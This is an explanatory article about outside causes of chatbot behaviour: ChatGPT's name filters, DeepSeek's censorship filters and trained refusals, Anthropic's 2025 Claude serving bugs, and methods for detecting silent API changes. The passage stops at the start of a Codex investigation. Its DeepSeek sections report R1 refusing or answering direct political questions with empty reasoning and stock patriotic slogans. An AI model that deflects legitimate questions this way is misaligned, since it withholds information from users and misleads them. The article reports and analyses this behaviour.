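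Suing OpenAI does not seem to have been enough to put someone on the list. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued the company for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had embezzled money, yet his name is not among the six that users found. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, giving three independent reasons (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). If OpenAI blocked names in 2023 partly because it feared such lawsuits, it now has somewhat less to fear, at least in the United States.

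### The cost of a blocked name

A filter that matches a name affects everyone who has it. One user entered David Mayer as their name in ChatGPT's settings, and the chatbot would not acknowledge it, according to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*. While the blocks lasted, a teacher with a pupil called David Faber could not have used ChatGPT to draft the boy's school report, and an accountant called Brian Hood could not have asked it to improve his CV. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that companies need a way to distinguish between people who share a name, "because obviously, there's lots of David Mayers out there". The watch list that caused the Manchester historian trouble had the same defect. His daughter Catherine told The New York Times that he would have "almost enjoyed" the ChatGPT affair, because it vindicated his efforts to deal with the problem.

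Blocking a name also disadvantages the person the company meant to protect. Hood's name is in the public record because he exposed a crime, and the block hides that along with the false story that he committed it. Turley described the choice as one between being "a gangster or a ghost". He wondered whether people might have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten, but conceded that American law has no established precedent for a right to be known. He argued that companies have little reason to reverse such erasures unless they are liable for them, so any remedy would probably have to come from legislation.

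OpenAI's choice in 2023 had some justification. An invented accusation of sexual harassment can do more damage than an error message, and the company had no reliable way to stop the model from producing one. A filter was quick and cheap to add, and it worked immediately in the app. But ChatGPT can invent a crime for almost anybody, and OpenAI cannot block every name. Techdirt therefore called the approach unsustainable, and thought that the responsibility should lie with people who publish a chatbot's claims without checking them. Even the people on the list were only partly protected, because a filter in the ChatGPT app would not affect other companies' products. When the Washington Post looked into the false story about Turley, it found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, was repeating it.

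### Blocking a name and erasing data

The EU's GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people demand that a company correct or erase data that is wrong. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues that a company does not meet this duty by merely stopping its chatbot from showing the false information.

The group has brought two complaints relevant to this point. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) announced one about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and the company had told him this was impossible. A name filter would not have helped much, because it would have hidden everything else about him along with the wrong birthday.

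The second complaint, from March 2025, concerned a far worse error. When a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to Smith (2025), in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI*, the reply got his home town and the number of his sons right, which made the rest more alarming. ChatGPT later began to search the web when people asked about individuals, and the story disappeared from its answers. In *AI hallucinations*, noyb objects that the incorrect data may still be in the system and that Holmen cannot be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model, an objection that applies at least as strongly to a name filter.

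Research on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something, supports the first part of this argument. *UNO* (2025), a paper on one such method, explains that suppressing an output does not imply that the data has left the model's parameters, and that an attacker may still be able to recover it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) also distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the output, and concludes that output filters are unlikely to produce perfect legal compliance.

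The same paper also shows why noyb's remedy might not work. Removing particular data from a large model is often infeasible, and even successful removal may not prevent the unwanted output, because these models produce statements that were never in their training data. The false stories about Turley and Holmen appear to be examples. ChatGPT cited a newspaper article about Turley that did not exist, so OpenAI had nothing to delete. The model had combined his name with patterns from stories about other people. If OpenAI retrained a model without any document mentioning Holmen, the new model might still invent something about him, perhaps more readily, since it would have fewer facts about him.

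A person in Holmen's position has two separate problems: what the company stores about him and what its chatbot tells people. A name filter addresses only the second, and only in one app. In his complaint, Holmen seeks more on both, asking that OpenAI delete the defamatory output and adjust the model so that its answers about him are accurate. Ireland's data protection regulator had taken over the case by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in about November 2026.

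## DeepSeek's disappearing answers, January 2025

In the last week of January 2025, the chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. New users soon found that it would start to answer a question about Chinese politics, then erase the answer in front of them and apologise. A filter erased these answers, but DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, so other people could run it without the company's app. When they did, the model still refused many such questions or answered them with official slogans.

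### What users filmed

One Reddit user recorded the screen while asking DeepSeek about a famous picture of a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. According to Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre*, the app began to describe the "Tank Man" photograph from the 1989 protests. Moments later, the message "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." replaced the text. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reports the same sequence for a question about the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. The app wrote paragraphs on human rights violations, then deleted them.

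When asked about criticisms of the Chinese government, DeepSeek replied, "Sorry, I'm not sure how to approach this type of question yet", and offered to chat about maths and coding. Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) describes refusals, erased replies and answers that followed the Communist Party's line. The results varied with the language of the question.

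In a later test, described in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, DeepSeek was listing Chinese Nobel laureates and had written "Liu", the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name, when the whole list vanished. The deletion looks like the result of a list of banned names, much like the one that stopped ChatGPT from writing "David Mayer". Based on hundreds of questions about labour rights, Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* concludes instead that DeepSeek blocks certain meanings, whatever words express them.

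### How the filter works

DeepSeek's description is consistent with both views. A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, explains that software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the answer to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, along with a list of eleven safety standards. V3's verdict determines whether the service retracts the exchange. Most of the standards concern violence, fraud, bad medical advice and the like, but one requires answers to comply with local policies and laws. The paper doesn't mention political censorship, though in China that standard would easily cover it.

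This description must either leave out part of the system or simplify it, because it places the check after each round of conversation, but the list of laureates vanished while DeepSeek was still writing it.

DeepSeek also tested R1 with and without the filter on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics. The filter raised the share of rejected questions from 5.6% to 27.3% and cut the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%. It therefore caused about four-fifths of the filtered service's rejections. The proportion could be quite different for political questions.

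For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested the political filter on DeepSeek's website by recording the data that reached the browser. In March 2025, they put 80 sensitive questions to the site in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and asked each version five times. The site, which was running V3 rather than R1, blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. Baidu's chatbot, the strictest of the five Chinese services in the study, blocked 186.

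When DeepSeek erased an answer, its server had usually already sent most of the text. A normal answer ended with the label "stop" and an erased one with "content_filter". This gave outsiders rare direct evidence that the model had written an answer and separate software had suppressed it.

The pattern of blocks fits this explanation. When DeepSeek rejected a question before answering, it did so in all five runs, as expected from a fixed rule. Erasures partway through or after an answer were less consistent, presumably because the model words its answer differently each time and only some versions contain something forbidden. "Who is the leader of China?" is an innocent question, but a correct answer includes the name Xi Jinping, and the site erased the answer in at least four out of five runs in every language.

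The same recordings also contain refusals that did not come from the filter. In 36 cases, V3's completed answer was only a stock apology from "an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". One of the questions was about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign.

### R1 without the app

Anyone with enough computing power can run the same R1 weights outside DeepSeek's service and see which refusals persist. Outsiders can't do this with most chatbots, because only the company can run the model.

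Meyer tried a quick version of this on a MacBook. The local model answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the Uyghurs, and gave information about Xi. It refused only to say whether Xi had done any bad things, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. Meyer was running a "distilled" model with eight billion parameters (individual weights), which DeepSeek had made by training a smaller existing model on R1's output. The full R1 has 671 billion, far too many for a laptop. The distilled model's answers are therefore weak evidence about R1 itself, and about whether nearly all the censorship was in the app.

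In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested the full model. They took sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and discarded any question that a model from any of three other companies flagged as harmful. Of the rest, they kept only the 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, so that total doesn't show how often R1 censors. A fairer test used 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86. Even on the Great Leap Forward, one of the least censored topics, it avoided two-thirds of the questions.

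Plain refusals made up 2.7% of the 10,030 censored replies. In the rest, R1 gave a short patriotic statement, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the reasoning was empty in both kinds of reply.

These replies came from the released weights, so DeepSeek's filter can't explain them. R1 also summarised and translated articles on the same subjects without any sign of censorship, which a keyword filter would have blocked. The censorship seems to be tied to direct questions, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained R1 on questions paired with approved answers.

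Such training would not need many examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its maths and science scores barely fell. It also began to censor its answers on some other sensitive topics.

They then put the 10,030 questions to other models:

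| Model | Where it ran | Share censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Released weights | 100%, because of how they chose the questions |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft's Azure cloud | 13.4% |
| Six models distilled from R1 | The researchers' own chips | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | Local copy | 0.13% |
| R1-1776, Perplexity's retrained R1 | Perplexity's API | 0% |

The figure for V3 shows that some of its censorship remains when the model runs on another company's servers. The low figures for the distilled models show why a test on a laptop can mislead. R1 censored 99.6% of the questions in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi, so the differences between languages that Radio Free Asia noticed could have come from the weights, the filter or both.

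The wording of a refusal also helps show whether it came from the model or a filter. The apology from a "helpful and harmless" assistant appears in answers from V3 on DeepSeek's website, from R1's released weights and from a distilled model. It must have been learned, because a local copy has no filter to insert it. In the tests described here, "beyond my current scope" appears only in DeepSeek's own service. The origin of the message about maths and coding is less certain. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the same sentence as an example of a model's own refusal.

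### When hosts give different answers

Developers could also use R1 through DeepSeek's API, without the app. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked it in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics that the Chinese authorities had censored. Only 12 requests got no answer. Four returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which clearly came from a filter. The other eight returned blanks, which an ordinary server fault could have caused. The study's 20 harmless control topics produced no blanks, but this doesn't rule out a server fault, because at a rate of about one blank in 80 requests, 20 requests would usually produce none.

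In 72 more cases, R1's reasoning discussed the topic, but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Qiu and colleagues could not see whether DeepSeek applied another filter between the reasoning and the answer, so the omissions might have come from training or from software. They also differ from the censored replies produced by the released weights, which had no reasoning at all. The researchers may have phrased their requests differently, or DeepSeek may have been serving a slightly different version of R1.

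Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about censored topics and released the result as R1-1776, which it described as free of censorship. Rager and colleagues tested a version with 70 billion parameters. It refused none of ten groups of politically sensitive topics with each weight stored at the usual 16 bits, but refused all ten when they stored the same weights at 8 bits.

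Companies often round a model's weights in this way, a process called quantization, to make it cheaper to run. Perplexity had checked the 16-bit version, but its API was serving the 8-bit one. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Perplexity's retraining had probably weakened the tendency to refuse that DeepSeek's training created, but not removed it, so a little rounding was enough to bring it back. A test of a model on one host can therefore give the wrong impression of the same model on another, and some differences between hosts are so small that only statistical tests reveal them.

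Two careful studies disagree about how much the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 censors. Rager and colleagues found that it refused a wide range of Chinese political topics that Llama 3.3, the Meta model it was built from, would discuss. In the *R1dacted* tests, the distilled model censored only 0.15% of the questions. The two groups asked different questions, and Rager and colleagues also counted refusals to write questions about a topic, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain such a large gap.

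### One product with both causes

Rager and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their tests whether a developer intended a refusal, since a model can also generalise from its training data in ways nobody planned. DeepSeek probably did intend R1's refusals, because Chinese rules require AI services to "uphold the core socialist values", and a model seems unlikely to produce such uniform patriotic statements by accident. If so, R1 learned to refuse, but this is not an alignment failure in the usual sense, because the company got the behaviour it wanted.

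A company under such rules has good reason to use both training and a filter. Training is unreliable, and V3 often refused a question in some runs but answered it in others. A filter can catch answers that training fails to prevent, and it is easier to update when a new subject becomes sensitive.

Alibaba's QwQ was much stricter on Alibaba's own website than when run locally, where it refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, so nearly all of its censorship came from the service. DeepSeek's service also had a filter, but R1 kept censoring without it. A user who watched an answer disappear could therefore tell that the product had a filter, but not whether the model had also learned to avoid the subject.

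## Claude's degraded answers, August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse, and many suspected Anthropic of quietly giving them a cheaper model. On 17 September the company published a postmortem in which it attributed the decline to three infrastructure bugs. The bugs started at different times and affected different models, and all three overlapped for about a week, so users' reports contradicted one another. The postmortem is much longer than OpenAI's seven-sentence explanation of ChatGPT's gibberish, and traces one of the bugs to the rounding of individual numbers.

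### The complaints and the first notices

By late August, developers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. A developer's blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), lists "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" among the problems in Claude Code. Language models also make mistakes like these when nothing is broken. Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in user feedback.

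From experience, Anthropic had some reason to doubt the complaints. Willison (2025) remarks that complaints about a model's decline often turn out to be unfounded. In April 2024, when users said that Claude 3 had deteriorated, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were loading the same model file and running exactly the same software, and that the company could see nowhere for "drift" to happen (reproduced in Willison, 2024). By August 2025 this argument no longer applied. Claude ran on three kinds of chip, each with its own code, and some servers had special settings for long texts, so answers could get worse while the model file stayed the same.

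On 29 August, Anthropic confirmed a first problem, which affected Opus 4.1, then its most capable model. According to the notice, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), some of the model's answers were less intelligent or malformed over 56.5 hours from 25 to 28 August, and it sometimes used tools wrongly in Claude Code. Anthropic attributed this to an update of its inference software, which it had reversed for Opus 4.1 and was still reversing for the older Opus 4.

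On the same day, a routine change to the servers made a separate bug in the mid-sized model, Sonnet 4, much worse. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. It had just published an explanation for one group of complaints, and engineers may have attributed some of the new ones to the same cause.

Anthropic's next notice, *Model output quality* (2025), appeared early on 9 September (UTC). It described two more bugs, one affecting only Sonnet 4 and the other affecting both Sonnet 4 and the small model Haiku 3.5. On 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3, an older model, to the list of affected models. The postmortem followed on 17 September.

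| Bug | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | Poorer answers |
| Faulty setting on TPU chips | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | Stray foreign characters, broken code |
| The same faulty setting | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | The same |
| Compiler fault in choosing tokens | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September | The likeliest token sometimes missing |
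| The same compiler fault | Opus 3, and possibly Sonnet 4 | Until 12 September for Opus 3 | Probably the same |

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about some dates. The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for the change that exposed the compiler fault, and the status page lists the Haiku problem as ending a day later than the postmortem does. The status page also described the routing bug as resolved on 9 September, but according to the postmortem, Anthropic finished installing the fix on its own service by 16 September and on Amazon's cloud by 18 September. Some requests may therefore have gone to the wrong servers after Anthropic declared the bug resolved.

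### Short requests on long-text servers

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens, enough for several long novels, and had set up separate servers for it. From 5 August, a bug sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, although the requests were short enough for the ordinary ones. On 29 August, a change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests across its machines, accidentally raised this share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

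Anthropic does not explain why a server that can handle a million tokens should give worse answers to a short question. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guesses that the long-text servers ran a version of the model with somewhat different training. If so, the bug sent questions to a model with different weights without altering any weights itself. Different settings could also explain the worse answers, even if the weights were the same. Developers often lengthen a context window by rescaling the numbers that encode each word's position in the text. Some software applies the same rescaling to texts of every length, which can make the model slightly worse on short ones.

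The routing was also "sticky", meaning that the server that answered a request would probably answer the follow-up requests too. Services commonly do this because the server can reuse part of its earlier work on the conversation. As a result, a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it.

Sticky routing concentrates bad answers among far fewer people, even when the share of misrouted requests is the same. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a conversation of 50 messages, and 0.8% of the 50,000 messages, or 400, go to the wrong server. If the service chose a server afresh for every message, about 331 people would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get exactly one. If the routing were perfectly sticky, eight people would get 50 bad answers each and the other 992 would get none. Those eight would be certain that Claude had changed, and their complaints would puzzle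 everyone else.

Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes. About 30% of Claude Code users who sent requests during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests affected was much lower, but programmers start many sessions. Someone who began 45 sessions, each with a 0.8% chance of landing on a wrong server, would have a 30% chance of at least one bad session. The real figure also includes the days around 31 August, when the risk was far higher.

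Anthropic did not publish how many of these users had only one message misrouted and how many had hours of poor work, so the misrouting could have been a minor nuisance for most of the 30% or a serious failure for many of them.

Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds had much less trouble. Misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and fewer than one request in 250,000 on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

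### Thai and Chinese characters

On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty setting on the servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared at that point. An answer to a question in English might have the Thai word for "hello" in the middle. Code could contain obvious syntax errors, such as a symbol where the programming language does not allow one.

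Anthropic reported that Claude's token probabilities were wrong, whereas OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's gibberish left it unclear whether the same was true there. The software that chose Claude's tokens could therefore have worked correctly and still printed Thai. Top-p sampling didn't prevent this because it removes only low-probability tokens, and the fault had given the Thai token a high probability.

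The foreign characters in Claude's answers were very unlikely to have come from training, because they started in three models on the same day and did not appear for customers who used Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A user could still reasonably have taken them for a learned quirk, since training does sometimes cause models to mix languages. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes an earlier experimental model that did so.

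The dates for the Opus models match those in the 29 August notice, so the faulty setting was presumably part of the update it describes. In that case, Anthropic had reversed the setting for Opus 4.1 by 28 August but left it in place for Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The company does not say why. It has since added a check for unexpected characters to the tests it runs before installing new software. Such a check is easy to write because Thai characters rarely belong in an answer to an English question, but it would not detect a wrong English word.

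### The missing top token

The compiler fault affected the step that selects the next token. Claude is too large for one chip, so Anthropic divides each copy among dozens of them, which leaves the probabilities for possible next tokens spread across different chips. Top-p sampling needs these probabilities sorted from highest to lowest, and sorting them across many chips takes time. Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most likely tokens and accepts some errors among the least likely, where they should make no noticeable difference. The fault sometimes caused this shortcut to drop the most likely token.

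In the following example, a hypothetical model completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is". Top-p is 0.999, so all five tokens remain available when the software works normally.

| Token | Working normally | Top token lost |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 60% | 0 |
| Sydney | 25% | 62.5% |
| Melbourne | 10% | 25% |
| Perth | 4% | 10% |
| Adelaide | 1% | 2.5% |

Without Canberra, the other four probabilities add up to 40%. The software divides each by 0.4 so that they add up to 100%, which raises Sydney from 25% to 62.5%. The model's calculations favoured Canberra, but the serving software discarded it, so a user who read that Sydney was the capital would wrongly blame the model's knowledge of geography.

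The fault did the most harm when one token was much more probable than any other. If several words would do equally well, losing one hardly matters. But if Canberra had a 99% chance and was dropped, the model had to choose among alternatives that together had only 1%. Code has many places where only one token is correct, such as a closing bracket or a variable name, so the fault probably harmed programmers more than people who wanted help with a letter.

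#### Two levels of precision

The history of this fault begins in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed a different one in its TPU software. When the temperature was zero, the software should always have chosen the most likely token, but it occasionally dropped that token. Engineers added a workaround that avoided the problem without removing its cause.

The cause was a difference in rounding. Claude calculates the probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, while part of the TPU works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format. Suiche explains in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* that bf16 stores only 7 bits for the digits of a number, while fp32 stores 23. A setting that is on by default lets XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's program into instructions for the chip, convert some steps to fp32 to make them faster. Different steps can then use different versions of the same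 number.

A simplified example, which is not Anthropic's code, shows how this can remove a token. Suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 40.1% and 40.0%. In bf16 both round to about 40.04%, while in fp32 they stay distinct. One step uses fp32 and calculates the highest probability as 40.1%. The next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it uses the bf16 values, so it discards the most likely token, which is now at 40.04%. Extra precision is normally harmless, but it causes an error here because only one of the two steps uses it.

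#### The workaround that hid a second fault

By August 2025 Anthropic's engineers had worked out the cause. They rewrote the sampling code to deal with the rounding, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. This exposed users to a second fault, in the approximate top-k operation, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The workaround had accidentally hidden this fault, perhaps because it kept the top token available whichever fault would have removed it.

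The newly exposed fault was very hard to diagnose because it appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests in a batch. It could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. When Anthropic ran its test code on ordinary processors instead of TPUs, the results were correct.

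Anthropic first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. Complaints about Opus 3 were later found to fit the same pattern, and the company reversed the change there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some other calculations to fp32. These changes slightly reduced efficiency. The company also worked with Google's XLA team on the compiler.

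Roune, who led software for an earlier generation of TPUs at Google, discusses the case in an essay on testing AI compilers. He considers XLA unusually well tested, but thinks approximate top-k was a new operation that evidently received too little testing. He places the fault in what he considers the worst class of bug, which gives wrong results only some of the time and never reports an error. He also distinguishes such bugs from an AI's own mistakes, which researchers can fix only by improving the model.

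Roune also suggests that a bug could make an assistant behave malevolently, though he calls this unlikely. A model represents some kinds of behaviour as directions in long lists of numbers, and a fault that occasionally flipped a number's sign might reverse one of those directions. The fault would have to affect the right numbers and leave most of the others intact, because random damage usually produces errors or nonsense, as it did in Claude's case. Someone who saw only the output could easily mistake such a bug for an alignment failure.

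### Why testing missed the bugs

Before releasing new serving software, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests. Engineers also try the model themselves, and the company first deploys the software to a small group of users. These checks did not catch the bugs. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a faulty line may notice when the program fails and correct it, so the final score can be normal even though the work took longer and annoyed the user.

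Averages also hide rare faults. If Claude solved 80% of a set of tasks normally and 40% on a wrong server, misrouting 0.8% of the requests would lower its overall score to 79.7%, a drop smaller than the ordinary noise in an evaluation. A test that goes straight to a correctly configured server will not detect a routing bug. Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, and to develop evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software.

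Privacy rules also slowed the search. Engineers at Anthropic have limited access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects people who discuss their health or their employer's secrets with Claude, but it also meant that the engineers often could not look at the exact exchange that had gone wrong. A fault that depends on batch size is hard to reproduce from a user's description. The company asked users to send examples with the "thumbs down" button or the /bug command in Claude Code, and said it would build debugging tools that do not require weaker privacy.

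Some engineers thought Anthropic's plans did not address the main problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who said the most interesting thing was the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single parts of a program. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its results for a person to read, and the remedies relied on more evaluations of the whole model.

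Hearn's criticism is partly persuasive. Ordinary tests can check whether a top-k operation has returned the largest number in a list, or whether a router has sent a short request to the right place, without a language model. But a single check of top-k would probably have passed, since the fault depended on the batch size and the neighbouring operations. The test would have had to run in many variations on real TPUs. Roune describes a tool from one of his own projects that automatically complicated existing tests in ways that should not have changed their results. It turned one test into about 20 and found many bugs.

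### Was Anthropic saving money?

Much of the anger came from a belief that the decline was deliberate. Users speculated that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had swapped the model. A 29 August post, reproduced by Suiche, alleged that the company was serving "quantized models during daytime". Quantizing a model means rounding its weights, which makes it cheaper to run, so a company might be tempted to do it at busy hours.

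The suspicion had some basis, since users knew that Anthropic had a reason to economise and that at least one update had gone wrong. InfoQ reports that Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged after the postmortem that the company had also had capacity problems during much of July and August. In its notice of 29 August, Anthropic said that it often made changes to improve efficiency, but always intended to keep the quality the same.

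On 9 September, Anthropic said that it never intentionally degraded its models because of demand or for any other reason. In the postmortem it wrote more bluntly, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." This version omits "intentionally" but makes sense only with it, since the bugs had plainly reduced quality. The company repeated the denial in April 2026, when it traced a new wave of complaints to changes in Claude Code and related products.

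Most of the evidence suggests that Anthropic did not deliberately serve a worse model. Printing Thai words or discarding the best token would save no money, and the way the faults varied between models and clouds looks much more like a series of accidents than a policy. But Anthropic did take risks to make Claude cheaper or faster to run, and it had adopted both the TPU optimisation and the approximate top-k shortcut for speed.

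People who thought Claude got worse at busy times may have been right. The compiler fault appeared only with certain batch sizes, and batch sizes usually change with the number of people using a service. Quality could therefore have varied with the time of day without anyone at Anthropic intending it. Anthropic did not say which sizes triggered the fault, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened.

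Reactions to the postmortem were mixed. Clive Chan, an engineer at OpenAI, congratulated the people who had found the bugs and written the report. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the harm to Anthropic's development speed and its customers. Kellogg appreciated the details but thought they were the bare minimum, and said Anthropic owed its users more.

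### What outsiders could check

The simplest test would have been to send the same questions to Claude through Anthropic's API and through Amazon Bedrock. The faulty TPU setting and the compiler fault did not affect Bedrock, and the routing bug affected it much less. A consistent difference between the two would have suggested that the cause was in the servers. But comparing the answers alone could not have identified the bug or shown whether it was accidental.

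Outsiders can also check some of the postmortem. Anthropic published short pieces of code that reproduce the rounding problem and the top-k fault, and programmers with access to a TPU can judge whether the explanation is plausible. Google's compiler team received the top-k example and was in a good position to object if it was wrong. But the figures for misrouted requests, and the claim that these bugs account for all the complaints, come from Anthropic's records.

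Researchers have since developed better ways to watch a model from outside. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite the Claude case as a reason for doing so. Their method uses prompts for which the two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. If one token's raw score is higher than the other's by *d*, its share of the choices between them at temperature *T* is

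$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

When two tokens tie, *d* is zero and each appears half the time. Suppose a change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises only to 50.2%, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its share rises above 99.9%, so the model gives the same answer nearly every time.

Chauvin and colleagues find such prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce different answers. They record how often each answer occurs, then repeat the prompts later and compare the frequencies. In tests on 131 services offering 78 models, most services had enough near-ties for the method to work, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also relied only on the model's output.

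Such monitoring would have been a good test of the accusation about quantized models, because if Anthropic had switched to less precise weights every morning, many of the ties would probably have broken each time. It would have been much less useful for detecting the routing bug in early August, when only about one probe in 125 would have reached a wrong server. It also requires a low temperature, which outsiders can no longer set on some newer models. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes repeating a fixed set of ordinary prompts instead and accumulating evidence of a change over time.

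Karvonen and colleagues tested their checking method on a fault closer to Claude's. They deliberately broke a sampler so that, in 1% of steps, it chose with equal probability among the model's two or 32 most likely tokens. But their method compares each answer with a trusted copy of the model, and only Anthropic could have supplied one for Claude.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an earlier project that checked 189 services hourly for more than four months, using the probabilities that some APIs report alongside each token. Claude's API did not report these probabilities, so this method could not have settled the dispute about Claude. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten companies they followed, which gives some idea of how common unannounced changes are. When they asked for an explanation, two companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to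 give details, and Nebius said it made changes regularly.

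## Complaints about OpenAI's Codex, 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, said that it had got worse since the company released a new model for it, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September. OpenAI assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time, and on 31 October it reported that they had found several small faults but no large one. In January 2026, an outside developer showed that the engineers had missed a fault that made some users' programs run more than ten times slower.

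### Complaints that OpenAI's figures did not show

In the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a developer claimed to have written over 300,000 lines of solid code with Codex in August. After mid-September, the developer said, about two-thirds of tasks hung or ended with "I could not do this task". Many others agreed. One user replied that Codex worked "insanely well" and asked the rest which version they used, what went wrong and how large their projects were. These were sensible questions because Codex was available as a website, a code editor extension and a command-line program, and the thread mixes complaints about the first two. Some people got bad code, while others had slow tasks or ran into usage limits, and these problems may have had different causes.

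The first developer also said that GPT-5 performed better in other companies' coding agents than in Codex. The cause could be a fault in Codex's harness, but it could equally be a difference in model weights, because Codex users had probably moved to GPT-5-Codex by then.

OpenAI had seen no immediate sign of trouble in its main product figures or in its employees' use of Codex. The employees' experience was weak evidence because not all of them had been using the same setup as the public. As one of its first steps, the team moved everyone at OpenAI to the public setup until the investigation ended.

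### How the team searched

The team announced its plan on 24 October. The next day it released a version of the command-line program with a better form for reporting problems. Engineers could now trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had produced it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

They also simplified the software by removing over 60 feature flags, with 80 more to follow. A feature flag is a switch that lets a company turn on a piece of code for some users and not others, so two users who seem to have the same product may be running different code. Sixty independent flags allow more than a quintillion combinations, which is too many to test.

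A small group then spent Monday to Friday thinking of possible causes and checking them one at a time, either ruling each one out or fixing the fault they found. One method used people's behaviour as a rough measure of quality. The engineers trained statistical models to predict, hour by hour, whether users would keep using Codex, based on the hardware, time of day, software version, subscription type and other details. If people whose requests went to one type of chip gave up sooner than everyone else, the engineers had reason to investigate that chip.

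### What it found

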